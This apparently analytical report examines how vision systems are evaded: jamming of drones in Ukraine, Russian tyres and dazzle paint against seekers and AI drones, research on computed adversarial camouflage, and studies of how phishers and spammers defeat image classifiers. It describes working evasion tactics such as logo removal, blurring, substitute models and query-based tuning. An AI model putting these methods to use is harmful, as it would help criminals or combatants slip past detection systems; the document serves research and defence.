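Much of this interference is aimed at drones, which can depend on radio in two ways. A long-range attack drone typically uses satellite navigation to reach fixed coordinates, so spoofing can send it somewhere else. A small first-person-view (FPV) drone is steered by a pilot watching its video. It can fly without GPS, but the pilot loses control if a jammer cuts the radio link.

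The radio link between pilot and drone is weakest near the target, where it matters most. If the pilot is 5 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power on the target is 500 metres from it, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 100 times as strong as the pilot's. The drone also drops low to attack, where hills and trees block the pilot's signal. At 90 kilometres an hour, it takes 20 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, and without the pilot's corrections it will probably miss a moving target.

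The best-known estimates of losses come from Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a defence think-tank in London, who base their work largely on interviews and visits in Ukraine. In *Meatgrinder* (2023), they estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and described Russian jamming systems along the whole front. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), they estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian first-person-view (FPV) drones fail to reach their targets, depending on the area and the pilot's skill.

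Neither number measures jamming alone. Drones also fail because of bad weather, flat batteries, faulty parts and gunfire, and a pilot whose screen goes blank can't always tell why. Ukraine's air force has a similar problem with the Russian drones that attack Ukrainian cities. Its tallies have often listed some as "lost" from radar, which it largely credits to electronic warfare, but many were unarmed decoys that may have run out of fuel. Jamming clearly destroys or diverts large numbers of drones, though nobody has published a reliable count. The evidence is much better for airliners because, unlike drones at the front, they broadcast their positions for anyone to record.

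Changes in drone design are stronger evidence than any of the estimates. In 2024 Russian units began to use FPV drones that trail a thin optical fibre from a spool, and Ukrainian units followed. The fibre carries the video and commands, so there is no radio link to jam. But the drone has to carry a heavy spool, often with 10 kilometres of fibre or more, and the fibre can snag or break. Armies would be unlikely to accept these drawbacks on a large scale if jamming were a minor problem.

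The other response is to let the drone finish the attack itself. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and onboard software keeps the target in the middle of the picture and steers towards it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a think-tank in Washington, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that such guidance can raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These are field estimates rather than results from a controlled trial, and crews may well save drones with this guidance for promising targets, which would inflate the difference.

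Some of this software simply stores the marked patch of the picture and searches for the closest match in the next frame, which takes no training on example images. More advanced versions use a trained detector that recognizes a tank or a truck and can find it again after losing track of it. A radio jammer has no effect on such a detector, so to defeat it a crew has to change what the camera records, with smoke, netting or perhaps paint.

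## Are armies using patterns to fool machine vision?

Russia has covered bombers with tyres and painted trucks in black-and-white patterns, probably to confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones that find targets with cameras. No published evidence shows that anyone computed these patterns to fool a vision model, or that the paint has protected any trucks. But several countries have funded research on computing such camouflage, and Russia has captured some of the drones it would want to fool.

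### Tyres on bombers

In late August 2023, satellite images showed strange coverings on a couple of bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 480 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. Sharper images showed that the coverings were tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* reported tyres on at least five Tu-95 and three Tu-160 bombers.

The War Zone, a military news site, thought the tyres were more likely there to confuse missiles than to shield the aircraft from exploding drones, the purpose some observers had suggested. Drones had attacked Engels-2 several times before, and no tyres had appeared then. Ukraine had also just adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land. A Ukrainian official told the site that the missile flies to the area by GPS, then uses an infrared camera to find a target that matches a stored picture. The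 adapted Neptune had a claimed range of only about 400 kilometres, so it couldn't have reached the base without further changes, but Russia may have been preparing for a longer-range version.

Matching a stored picture doesn't require a trained model. Suppose a missile stores six brightness values for a strip across a wing: 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, where 0 is the ground and 1 is the wing. It measures the correlation between these values and what its camera records, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for unrelated pictures. If tyres hide two parts of the wing, the camera records 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the correlation drops to 0.5. A missile that needs at least 0.7 would break off the attack, so the tyres would have worked without fooling a machine-learning model.

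At a public discussion in September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (which directs American forces in the Middle East), called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" of something that makes it hard for many computer-vision models to recognize a plane. The headline of The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presents her remark as American confirmation of Russia's purpose.

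Her quoted remarks don't go that far. They describe how tyres affect models, and she cited no Russian order or intercepted message. Her main point was that soldiers need to retrain models quickly. She imagined spending six months teaching a model to cope with tyres, only for the enemy to put something else on the wings the next day. This suggests she thought the tyres were a deliberate deception. Her job probably gave her access to test results, so the remarks are good evidence that tyres can confuse some models. They are weaker evidence of what Russia intended, and they don't show that any missile missed a bomber because of tyres.

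Russia has also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, and the outline of a submarine at a naval base. Unlike the tyres, which are meant to prevent an attack, these decoys are meant to attract one. An outline could mislead a person studying satellite images as well as a missile, so the decoys are weak evidence of an attempt to fool machine vision in particular.

### Striped trucks and painted drones

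The painted trucks are more relevant because the drones that target them do use trained models. *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* (Khomenko) traces a picture of a painted KamAZ truck to a report of 30 May 2026 by Defense Express, a Ukrainian military news site. Two days after that report, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described two patterns on KamAZ and Ural trucks, one with broad, fairly straight stripes and the other with swirling shapes like leaves. Both covered most of the truck, including the wheels and tyres.

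According to *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), from the Russian site www1.ru, the truck's paint was meant to counter the optical systems of the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article republished by Modern Ghana, quotes Russian military bloggers who gave a similar explanation, though one doubted that the paint would have any effect on modern algorithms. These sources are informal, but they have little reason to invent a Russian countermeasure and then dismiss it.

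The broadcaster RFE/RL asked two specialists how the paint might work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy explained that a detector learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels. Forest green paint and the letter "Z" would be obvious cues for a Russian military truck. If the training pictures contain no striped trucks, he said, the stripes would certainly affect the detector's performance. He also said that military models have to be narrow. A model trained to find military buses should not also report school buses, but this narrowness makes it more likely to miss a military vehicle that looks unusual.

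Todd Humphreys, the GPS researcher from the previous section, said that the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution". It could do this even if nobody computed a gradient to design the pattern. But even if the stripes make a KamAZ unfamiliar to a detector, it still has a truck's outline and shadow, which may be enough for the detector to find it.

Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was adapting too. It declined to discuss specifics, so it's unclear from its statement whether the paint had caused any trouble.

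Some Russian drones now have dazzle paint as well, according to a Spanish version of an Economist article in Infobae. The article presumes that the paint makes them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify. On at least some drones, a bold pattern could instead help other Russian drones recognize them. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that V2U attack drones use visual markings to coordinate in groups. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without pictures of particular drones and some knowledge of their software.

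### How much does the Hornet decide for itself?

The Hornet is a small fixed-wing drone that destroys itself when it hits its target. Ukraine has used it against trucks on roads far behind the front. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) cites Ukraine's defence ministry as saying that AI lets such drones operate despite heavy jamming. Khomenko's *Ukraine’s Hornet Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* describes footage from April 2026 of a Hornet hitting trucks, reportedly without manual correction in the final phase.

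*Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026) gives the most detailed account, based on an interview with an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov. The officer said that the AI can identify a target, attack it and steer the drone through the final approach without an operator. The corps' policy, however, is that a person decides whether to strike. Brave1 also says that a human authorizes every strike. These statements are compatible because the software can find a truck and an operator can then approve or reject the attack.

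Use of the Hornet has grown since the painted trucks appeared. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 in the three months to September. Most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The source didn't say how often the AI found the target before an operator did, and finding the target is the step that paint is most likely to disrupt. Once an operator has marked a truck, the software only has to follow it, and bold stripes might make that easier.

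### Would the paint work?

Some critics argue that the paint defeats itself because a striped truck is easier for a human operator to spot. Newdick's reply is that Russia presumably wants to avoid detection while the drone is searching by itself. How much this helps depends on how closely the operator is watching. If the detector finds a truck with probability d and the operator independently spots it with probability h, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

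1 − (1 − d)(1 − h)

The table uses invented figures for an operator who watches one drone's video closely and for one who is supervising several drones.

| Operator | Truck | Detector finds it | Operator spots it | At least one finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching one drone | Ordinary | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Watching one drone | Striped | 20% | 80% | 84% |
| Supervising several | Ordinary | 80% | 10% | 82% |
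| Supervising several | Striped | 20% | 20% | 36% |

Paint that almost completely defeats the detector makes little difference if the operator is watchful, but cuts the chance of being found by more than half if the operator is busy. The Azov officer said that AI lets his unit launch several drones at once, so paint could become more useful as operators rely more on alerts from the software.

Thermal cameras are a more serious problem for the Russians. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher quoted by Modern Ghana, said that dazzle paint would offer very little protection if the drone mainly detects heat. Fast Company (2026) claims that a painted truck is thermally identical to any other, which is probably too strong. Black paint absorbs more sunlight than white paint, so the stripes could differ slightly in temperature on a sunny day, but they wouldn't hide a hot engine. The Hornet's manufacturer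 doesn't disclose even general specifications, according to *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), so it isn't clear how much the drone relies on heat.

Ukraine could also retrain its models. Humphreys estimated that this would take thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which Russia could change the pattern and Ukraine would have to start again. Repainting is cheap, but developers don't have to wait for thousands of photographs, because they can render a computer model of a KamAZ in many different patterns and train on the results. If they vary the stripes enough, the detector may learn to ignore paint and rely on shape.

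Newdick suggests that a drone could learn to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan warns that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern might react to something similar, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle. That risk is a strong reason not to use stripes as the only cue for an attack.

Another objection, from Ukrainian analysts quoted by the news agency UNIAN, is that dazzle paint makes practically no sense against machine vision. British ships wore it in the First World War to make their course and speed hard to judge, and the analysts argue that machine vision works quite differently. They are right about that, but the trucks don't need to disguise their course to confuse a detector.

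### What the strike data can show

No published data compare strikes on painted and unpainted trucks. According to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, which relays a Telegraph article, the monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May. The group did not separate painted vehicles from unpainted ones, and the paint became widely known only at the end of that month.

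On 9 June, Altman published the Azov officer's claim that no Russian tactic was protecting the supply routes effectively. The officer mentioned nets and guards with shotguns, but not paint. He also has an obvious reason to play down any countermeasure that works. The use of thousands of Hornets over the summer is also weak evidence that the paint doesn't work, because most of the trucks may have been unpainted.

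To tell whether the paint protects trucks, we need to know how common painted trucks are on the road as well as among those hit. Suppose 5% of the trucks on a highway are striped, but only 1% of those hit are. A striped truck would then face about a fifth of the risk of an ordinary one. If striped trucks made up 5% of both groups, the paint would appear to have no effect. Videos of strikes can't show whether the paint works, because a unit has no strike to publish when its drone flies past a truck without detecting it.

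Even with good records from the First World War, it is unclear whether dazzle paint protected ships. Fast Company cites a British Admiralty analysis from 1918, in which submarines attacked dazzle-painted ships in 1.47% of sailings and plain ships in 1.12%. But 43% of the painted ships hit by torpedoes sank, compared with 54% of the plain ones. Differences between the ships or their routes could explain both results. Similarly, if Russia sends its painted trucks down the most dangerous roads, comparing their losses with those of plain trucks won't show whether the paint works.

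A controlled test would be more informative. The Hornet's manufacturer could paint a pattern on a truck, fly the drone over it at several heights, and compare the detector's scores with its scores for the same truck in plain green. If anyone has done this, they haven't published the results.

### The four conditions

The trucks come closer to a confirmed case than the tyres do, but both fall short.

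| Condition | Tyres on bombers | Paint on trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile actor | Russian forces; purpose inferred | Russian forces; purpose stated by bloggers and a Russian outlet |
| System in service | Missiles in service, but perhaps no trained model | Hornet in service with a trained detector; no published record of a particular encounter |
| Optimized input | No evidence | No evidence |
| Public evidence | Satellite images | Photographs and statements, but no detector records |

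The main reason to doubt that the painted patterns are adversarial examples is that they may not have been optimized. An algorithm could have produced paint this rough, because a programmer can restrict one to two colours and broad strokes. But the photographs show different designs within days of each other, and a computed pattern usually depends on where each part is placed. If Russia had found one design that reliably defeated the Hornet, it would probably have used stencils to copy it from truck to truck. The variety is consistent with crews trying out designs by hand, so the patterns are most likely hand-made evasion.

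Researchers could look for signs of optimization without access to the Hornet. They could recreate a photographed truck on a computer and run the random-pattern comparison from the first section on common open-source detectors.

### Military research on computed camouflage

Military researchers have published methods for designing such patterns by computer. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, many of them at the Dutch research organization TNO, optimized patches to hide large military assets such as planes from detectors that analyse aerial pictures. A patch could hide a whole plane while covering only a small part of it. The researchers considered this a realistic alternative to camouflage nets, but they added the patches to existing pictures and didn't print them for real aircraft.

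*FCA* (2021), by Wang, Jiang and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, presents a pattern that covers an entire car. A pattern on one side of a vehicle stops working when the camera moves to the other side, so the team rendered the car from many angles and adjusted the whole surface to lower the detector's score. They tested the pattern in a driving simulator and on a toy car. This method is closer to what an army would need for a truck, but neither test involved a real vehicle.

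The United States has put much of its published effort into defence. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced GARD, a programme to make models harder to deceive. It supported free software for testing models against attacks. DARPA's newer programme, SABER, aims to build a red team that can test AI-enabled battlefield systems under realistic conditions. Good defensive testing requires working attacks, so the United States could also learn from both programmes how to fool an enemy's models. Neither programme is evidence that American forces have used computed camouflage in the field.

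RAND, an American research organization that often works for the Pentagon, has argued that the danger is smaller than academic papers imply. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues studied attacks that hide objects from military AI. They concluded that many are impractical, because the attacker has to know too much about the system or has no workable way to deliver the attack, and that ordinary methods of hiding things are often cheaper and more effective. They also noted that combining several models or types of sensor weakens the attacks further. The striped trucks fit this assessment, since the crews appear to have chosen a cheap method that requires no knowledge of the drone's model.

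### Patches in the Mojave Desert

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a physical test by several of the same researchers. They prepared several versions of a widely used detector, including three that they trained further on pictures from satellites, aircraft or a low-flying drone. They then optimized patches with full access to each version.

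The table gives their results for the larger patches, 320 pixels wide, inserted into existing pictures. Average precision falls when a detector misses objects or reports objects that aren't there, while average recall falls only when it misses or misplaces real ones. Both range from 0 to 1.

| Extra training pictures | No patch (precision / recall) | Random patch | Optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|
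| Satellite | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| Aircraft | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Low-flying drone | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

The optimized patch ruined the precision of both detectors that had worked reasonably well without it, but it affected their recall differently. The detector trained on aircraft pictures missed almost all the cars. The one trained on drone pictures still found nearly as many vehicles as before, but it also reported many that did not exist. A patch that only adds false detections would be of little use to an army trying to hide a truck.

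For the physical test, the team printed patches up to 1.2 metres square. They attached some to a Jeep and laid others along its route on a desert property in California. A drone filmed 22 video sequences, mostly from about 120 metres up. The researchers found no frames in which the patches worked as intended.

They checked for simple mistakes, but the printed patches produced false detections when photographed close up with a phone, and a patch inserted digitally into a picture of the desert also worked. The most likely problem was therefore size. In one digital test, shrinking either the patch or the picture around it to 89.5% of its original size removed the effect.

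The mismatch in the field was much larger. In the satellite pictures, each pixel covered 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represented a square 48 metres across. The printed version was about 40 times smaller. Through a typical drone lens at the usual filming height, it would have been about 12 pixels wide, too few to preserve a pattern designed with 160. The team also did not use expectation over transformation, the usual way to make a pattern work in different views, except for one patch that they optimized for sizes between half and double.

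These choices make the result weaker evidence that a well-prepared army would fail. A designer who knew the camera and the height of the drone could compute a larger, coarser pattern for that view. Du, Chen and colleagues had more success in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022). Their printed patches, placed on or near real cars, made a detector much less effective on images taken from above. Computed camouflage can therefore work against overhead cameras, though its success evidently depends on the conditions.

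The same arithmetic limits what paint can achieve. A Hornet typically flies at 300 to 500 metres. From 400 metres, through the same lens, a truck eight metres long would be about 24 pixels long, and a stripe half a metre wide would cover one or two pixels. A fine computed pattern would blur into grey. Broad stripes might stay visible, especially if the Hornet has a zoom lens, so a computed design for a truck could look fairly similar to one a soldier made up.

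### Could captured drones supply the model?

An army that wanted to compute a pattern could start with the enemy's crashed drones. If a drone detects targets without a radio link, its model has to be on board. Recovering the model's weights would allow a white-box attack. If the weights were unreadable but the drone's computer still ran, the army could query the model instead.

Russia has had opportunities to try. Shumlianskyi reports that it has collected the remains of many downed Hornets. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russian forces captured a Hornet in May 2026 and took it apart. According to the article's headline, they did so without the software that makes the drone work.

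That claim deserves some caution. A Hornet that can recognize trucks by itself must carry at least part of the software. The developer may have encrypted it, or the crash may have destroyed the storage, but Ukrainian journalists would be unlikely to know what Russian engineers had extracted. It is safer to say only that no public evidence shows Russia obtained a working copy of the model.

Published teardowns of Russian drones focus on hardware. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found a small computer with an NVIDIA Jetson Orin processor in a V2U drone. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* describes another Jetson module in the Lancet-3, which processes images and follows targets. A drone with these parts can run a trained detector,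 but neither teardown is known to have recovered the detector's weights.

Ukraine may have more to gain from patterns that fool machine vision than Russia does. According to CSIS, intercepted Russian V2U drones lacked the communication parts an operator would need to control them, and they appeared to choose targets on their own. If no person is watching, a pattern would only have to fool the model. No public report describes Ukraine computing such a pattern to protect its own vehicles.

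A designer can use the camera and lens from even a badly damaged drone to work out how many pixels a truck will fill from a given height, and therefore how coarse the pattern has to be. Russia could then train a substitute detector on photographs of its own trucks, which it can take as needed, and hope that a pattern computed on the substitute also fools the Hornet.

The pattern would also have to work on other drones that fly over the same roads. The Azov officer said that his corps flies Hornets, Darts and other types, and Bondar's report for CSIS describes Ukrainian companies developing separate AI software for many kinds of drone. A pattern that fooled one detector might fail against another. The officer also said that everything from navigation to control systems can change within three months, so a pattern computed from a drone captured in May might have to work against a different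 model by August.

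## Why do attackers who face image classifiers rarely compute gradients?

Criminals online mostly get past image classifiers with edits that take little skill or effort, such as cropping a logo or blurring a photograph. These edits often work. An optimized attack takes more preparation, and the attacker usually can't see the model or quickly learn how it classified an image. The same reasons apply to attacks on many cameras, though less strongly where a single success is worth a lot of money.

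Phishers and spammers are useful to study because they face image classifiers every day and researchers can collect the images they send. Researchers can then work out what the senders changed and count the methods. Nobody has a comparable collection from street cameras or cars.

### A month of doubtful phishing pages

The best-known study grew out of a 2022 seminar where, as Apruzzese and colleagues recall, people from industry repeatedly told academics that real attackers guess. After finding no cases in the AI Incident Database, the researchers asked a security company for data from its phishing detector. The detector judges a web page by its appearance, using separate image classifiers to identify logos, compare the page with genuine sites and detect login forms. It then scores the page, and a human analyst reviews the page if the score is inconclusive.

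In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. The researchers concentrated on the 40 websites that phishers imitated most and started from 9,174 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. Two researchers reviewed screenshots until they had found 100 possible adversarial examples, which took about 4,600 pages. The other pages they reviewed were out of distribution, for instance because they had a new logo or a background that the detector had never seen. On their poster, Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to natural changes that its developers couldn't predict.

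They then sorted the 100 candidates by tactic. Some pages used several, so the counts add up to 147.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images, overlaid or in a grid | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
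| Masking | 3 |

Phishers have used tricks like cropping and blurring for decades to stop software from reading the text in a picture, and none of these tricks requires a gradient. But Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule gradients out, because they can't tell from an "evasive" page whether its maker computed gradients or guessed. They have published the 100 screenshots online, so others can at least check how they sorted them.

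The sample also leaves out any page that the detector confidently classified as harmless, because only uncertain cases joined the queue. The study is therefore good evidence about attacks that produce an uncertain classification, but weaker evidence about those that fool the detector completely.

A phisher has to fool the victim as well as the model, but crude changes to a page don't necessarily reduce the number of victims. For *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) obtained hundreds of phishing pages that had slipped past a company's stricter threshold. Most were so poorly made that a person would probably become suspicious. The researchers showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Participants easily recognized some of the pages, but others deceived most of them, including IT experts.

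### Removed logos and old logos

For a larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) used two years of phishing pages, 451,514 in all, that imitated 270 brands. They retrained several published detectors to cover the same brands, tested them, and sorted by hand 6,000 pages that the detectors missed, 1,000 for each of six detectors.

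Four of the six detectors rely on logos. Between 35% and 76% of the phishing pages they missed had a visible difference, such as a missing logo, new colours or extra text. Other pages exploited how a detector works. For example, PhishIntention checks whether a page asks for a password, so a phisher can evade it by sending victims to the form through a QR code.

Not every difference was an attempt to evade detection. For Phishpedia, another of the logo detectors, 19% of the misses showed an outdated logo, perhaps only because the phisher had copied an old page. Many of the misses were due to gaps in the detector's reference list. When the researchers added more logos to the list, Phishpedia caught 88% of the pages that imitated brands it knew, up from 74%.

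One finding offers weak evidence that some attackers do more than guess. Of 206 logos that looked almost genuine but that the detector Phishpedia missed, 190 had similarity scores between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83. Ji and colleagues think this could indicate adversarial manipulation. However, every missed logo has to score below the threshold, and a decent copy would naturally score not far below it. The researchers had also retrained the detector themselves, so no phisher could have tuned a page against that exact version. Stronger evidence would be an unusual number of pages just below a deployed detector's threshold and very few just above it.

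The researchers also made their own altered logos for 110 brands and paired them with lookalike web addresses. The table shows how often two of the detectors still caught the fake pages.

| Logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.7% | 23.9% |
| Removed | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Colours replaced | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Blurred | 32.2% | 9.2% |
| Upper and lower case changed | 35.6% | 11.1% |
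| Computed perturbation, best of five methods | 52.7% | 20.0% |

Deleting the logo worked far better than the best computed perturbation. Perturbations tuned more thoroughly to each detector might have worked better, but a phisher can delete a logo in seconds. Rotating the logo, another simple change, made almost no difference to either detector.

### Advertisements that pass pornography filters

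Pornographic spam is harder for the attacker because the picture has to remain attractive. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched about four million images from the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba and the Chinese microblog Sina Weibo. Their software selected pictures with text or a QR code, then checked each person in them separately for explicit content. It ran the suspicious pictures through four widely available filters, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept those that fooled at least one.

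This produced over 4,000 altered advertisements. The spammers had added noise or textures, blurred parts of the picture, or turned it grey, which defeats filters that look for skin colours. One picture showed different content on a white browser background than on a black one. About 36% of the advertisements got past all four filters, but the researchers had excluded any that all four caught, so this isn't the success rate of altered pictures in general.

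Yahoo had published its model in 2017, so anyone could have computed gradients on it and hoped that the resulting perturbation would also fool other filters. Such a perturbation can be almost invisible, whereas the spammers' noise was clearly visible. Yuan and colleagues examined Yahoo's model and found that the spammers' alterations disrupted the edges its first layer extracts from a picture. A spammer could make such alterations with an ordinary photo editor.

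The rest of the operation shows that the spammers wanted customers to see their contact details. One campaign used 1,325 pictures to promote more than seven sex apps. Across the two platforms, 1,676 of the accounts that spread such pictures were hijacked from legitimate users. Some spammers took other people's advertisements, erased the contact details and reused the pictures. A spammer succeeds if enough customers see the contact details before a moderator removes the picture, whether the filter failed, the moderators were slow or the platform never checked the picture.

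### A contest with unlimited attempts

Criminals might use simple methods only because they lack the skill for anything else. A 2021 contest for security enthusiasts partly tests this explanation. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to rewrite the pages' code so that each page looked the same but got a phishing probability below 0.1 from all seven detectors. They could make unlimited queries over six weeks, and every query returned a probability. Ties went to the team with the fewest queries.

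Four teams achieved a perfect score, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to build a copy of the detectors. That takes many queries, so they dropped the plan when they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred, and relied on their knowledge of web code instead. The person in third place also relied on expertise. The team in fourth place probably automated its search.

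The third-placed contestant, who worked alone, used almost twice as many queries as the winning pair but finished on day 12. The pair made their last submission on day 42. If everyone had worked throughout, that would be 84 person-days of work against 12. The true difference is probably smaller, because the winners deliberately waited to see what their rivals did. A criminal would probably prefer the method that was ready a month earlier, despite the extra queries.

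The contest shows that skilled people may choose not to compute an attack even when they know how. Automated search worked too, since the fourth team used it and also got a perfect score, but the rules penalized the team for sending so many queries. The detectors examined the code of web pages, so the result is only weak evidence about image classifiers.

### When the model is only one obstacle

A deployed classifier rarely works alone. Facebook's defence against spam, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe with help from a co-author at its parent company, has four layers:

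1. **Automation.** The system looks for scripts and bots, which also stops anyone who sends many test pictures in a short time.
2. **Access.** It looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. **Activity.** It looks for behaviour that is unusual for a real user, such as acting too fast.
4. **Application.** Models examine the content itself, for example to detect nudity.

Most academic attacks target only the last layer, the content model. Suppose each of the four layers lets through half of the spam posts that reach it, so one post in 16 gets past them all. An optimized picture that always fools the content model would raise this to one in eight, but so would stolen accounts that always pass the access check. A sensible spammer would work on whichever layer is easiest to beat.

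The layers also make it hard for spammers to learn from failure. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the company may respond to the same post in different ways, such as deleting it, asking the user to solve a puzzle, banning the account or waiting. This description comes from the company itself and includes no figures for how much each layer catches, so it's good evidence of how the system works but not of how well it works.

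Adding components to a system doesn't always make it safer. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied Gmail's defences, where a model identifies each file's type, and found that attacks on such a component can weaken or bypass the whole pipeline. An attacker who knows that the other parts depend on one model has good reason to concentrate on it.

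Phishers get even less feedback than spammers. To find out whether a security company's detector had caught a page, they would have to buy the company's product, visit the page and wait to see whether it was added to a blocklist. At one result a day, a search that needed 50 results would take seven weeks, and by then the company may have changed the model. The research literature is a poor guide to the time, money and effort such a search takes. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave any cost in money, and none measured human effort.

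### What an optimized attack has to earn

Computing the perturbation may be one of the cheaper steps in an attack. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in 2022 that the expensive part was building a tool that could produce varied attacks without an obvious watermark.

Assume that the phisher's time costs $200 a day. Hand-made changes take one day to devise and get 30% of the pages past the detector. An optimized attack takes 20 days, mostly to train a substitute model and build the tool, but gets 50% past. Either way, a page costs $5 to put online and earns $50 if it gets through. For N pages, the profit in dollars is:

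Hand-made: N × (0.3 × 50 − 5) − 200 = 10N − 200

Optimized: N × (0.5 × 50 − 5) − 4,000 = 20N − 4,000

The phisher could also choose the hand-made method and spend the $3,800 saved on another 760 pages, which the last column shows.

| Planned pages | Hand-made | Optimized | Hand-made, plus 760 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $800 | −$2,000 | $8,400 |
| 380 | $3,600 | $3,600 | $11,200 |
| 1,140 | $11,200 | $18,800 | $18,800 |
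| 2,000 | $19,800 | $36,000 | $27,400 |

The optimized attack does better than the same number of hand-made pages once the phisher publishes more than 380. But up to 1,140 pages, the phisher does better by spending the same money on a larger number of hand-made pages. If the company retrains its detector every month and the phisher has to start again, both thresholds apply to the number of pages published each month.

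The most important assumption is the 50% success rate. If the substitute model is too different from the real one and only 30% of the optimized pages get through, the extra work is never worthwhile. If the attack transfers well, a large gang would have good reason to invest in it, as would a criminal who sells phishing tools and can spread the cost across many customers. The economic argument explains why most attackers don't compute gradients, but it doesn't rule out exceptions.

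### Hand-made looks and automated tuning

A picture can look hand-made even if an algorithm tuned it. Push Security's *Visual obfuscation* describes phishing kits that automatically vary logos, colours, backgrounds and layouts. If such a kit published 100 versions of a page, kept the ten that survived longest, made new variations of those and repeated the process several times, it would be using the detector's output to optimize the page. An analyst might still notice only a blurred blue logo.

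An attacker could optimize an attack without gradients. An appendix to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* notes that an attacker could make random changes and keep the best one each time. The title of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* could therefore be true even if some attackers optimize.

Push Security's examples show that phishing kits vary their pages, but not that they select the versions that survive. A kit may vary its pages only so that defenders can't use one to recognize another. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* agrees that blind changes, which require neither queries nor knowledge of the model, are the most practical attacks on network monitoring. A phishing kit's code would show whether it records which versions survive and uses them to produce the next ones, which would mean it is optimizing.

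### From web pages to cameras

Attackers probably prefer simple methods against physical perception systems too. A driver who wants to avoid a toll can buy reflective film, and a burglar can wear a hood. Some simple methods don't require the system to make a mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues cite experiments in which real cars stopped for a "phantom", a flat image of a person. The cars were following a sensible policy of stopping for anything shaped like a human.

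Secrecy also protects police cameras, but an attacker who rents a car gets much better feedback than a phisher does, because the attacker can see within seconds whether the car brakes.

The main difference is the number of attempts. A phisher can profit even if 70% of the pages fail, and a failed page has few consequences. Someone at an airport gate may get only one attempt, and failure could mean arrest, so they may not be able to make up for a low success rate by trying many times. Under the invented figures above, raising the chance of success in a single attempt from 30% to 50% would justify the extra $3,800 if success were worth more than $19,000. A large theft or a military target could easily be worth that much.

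However, the costs would be higher too, because the attacker has to print the pattern and test it outdoors. The gain may also be smaller, since most patterns failed in the 2024 tests on production cars. An army can afford more trials than a phisher can, but it also has smoke and netting, which may work against many models at once.

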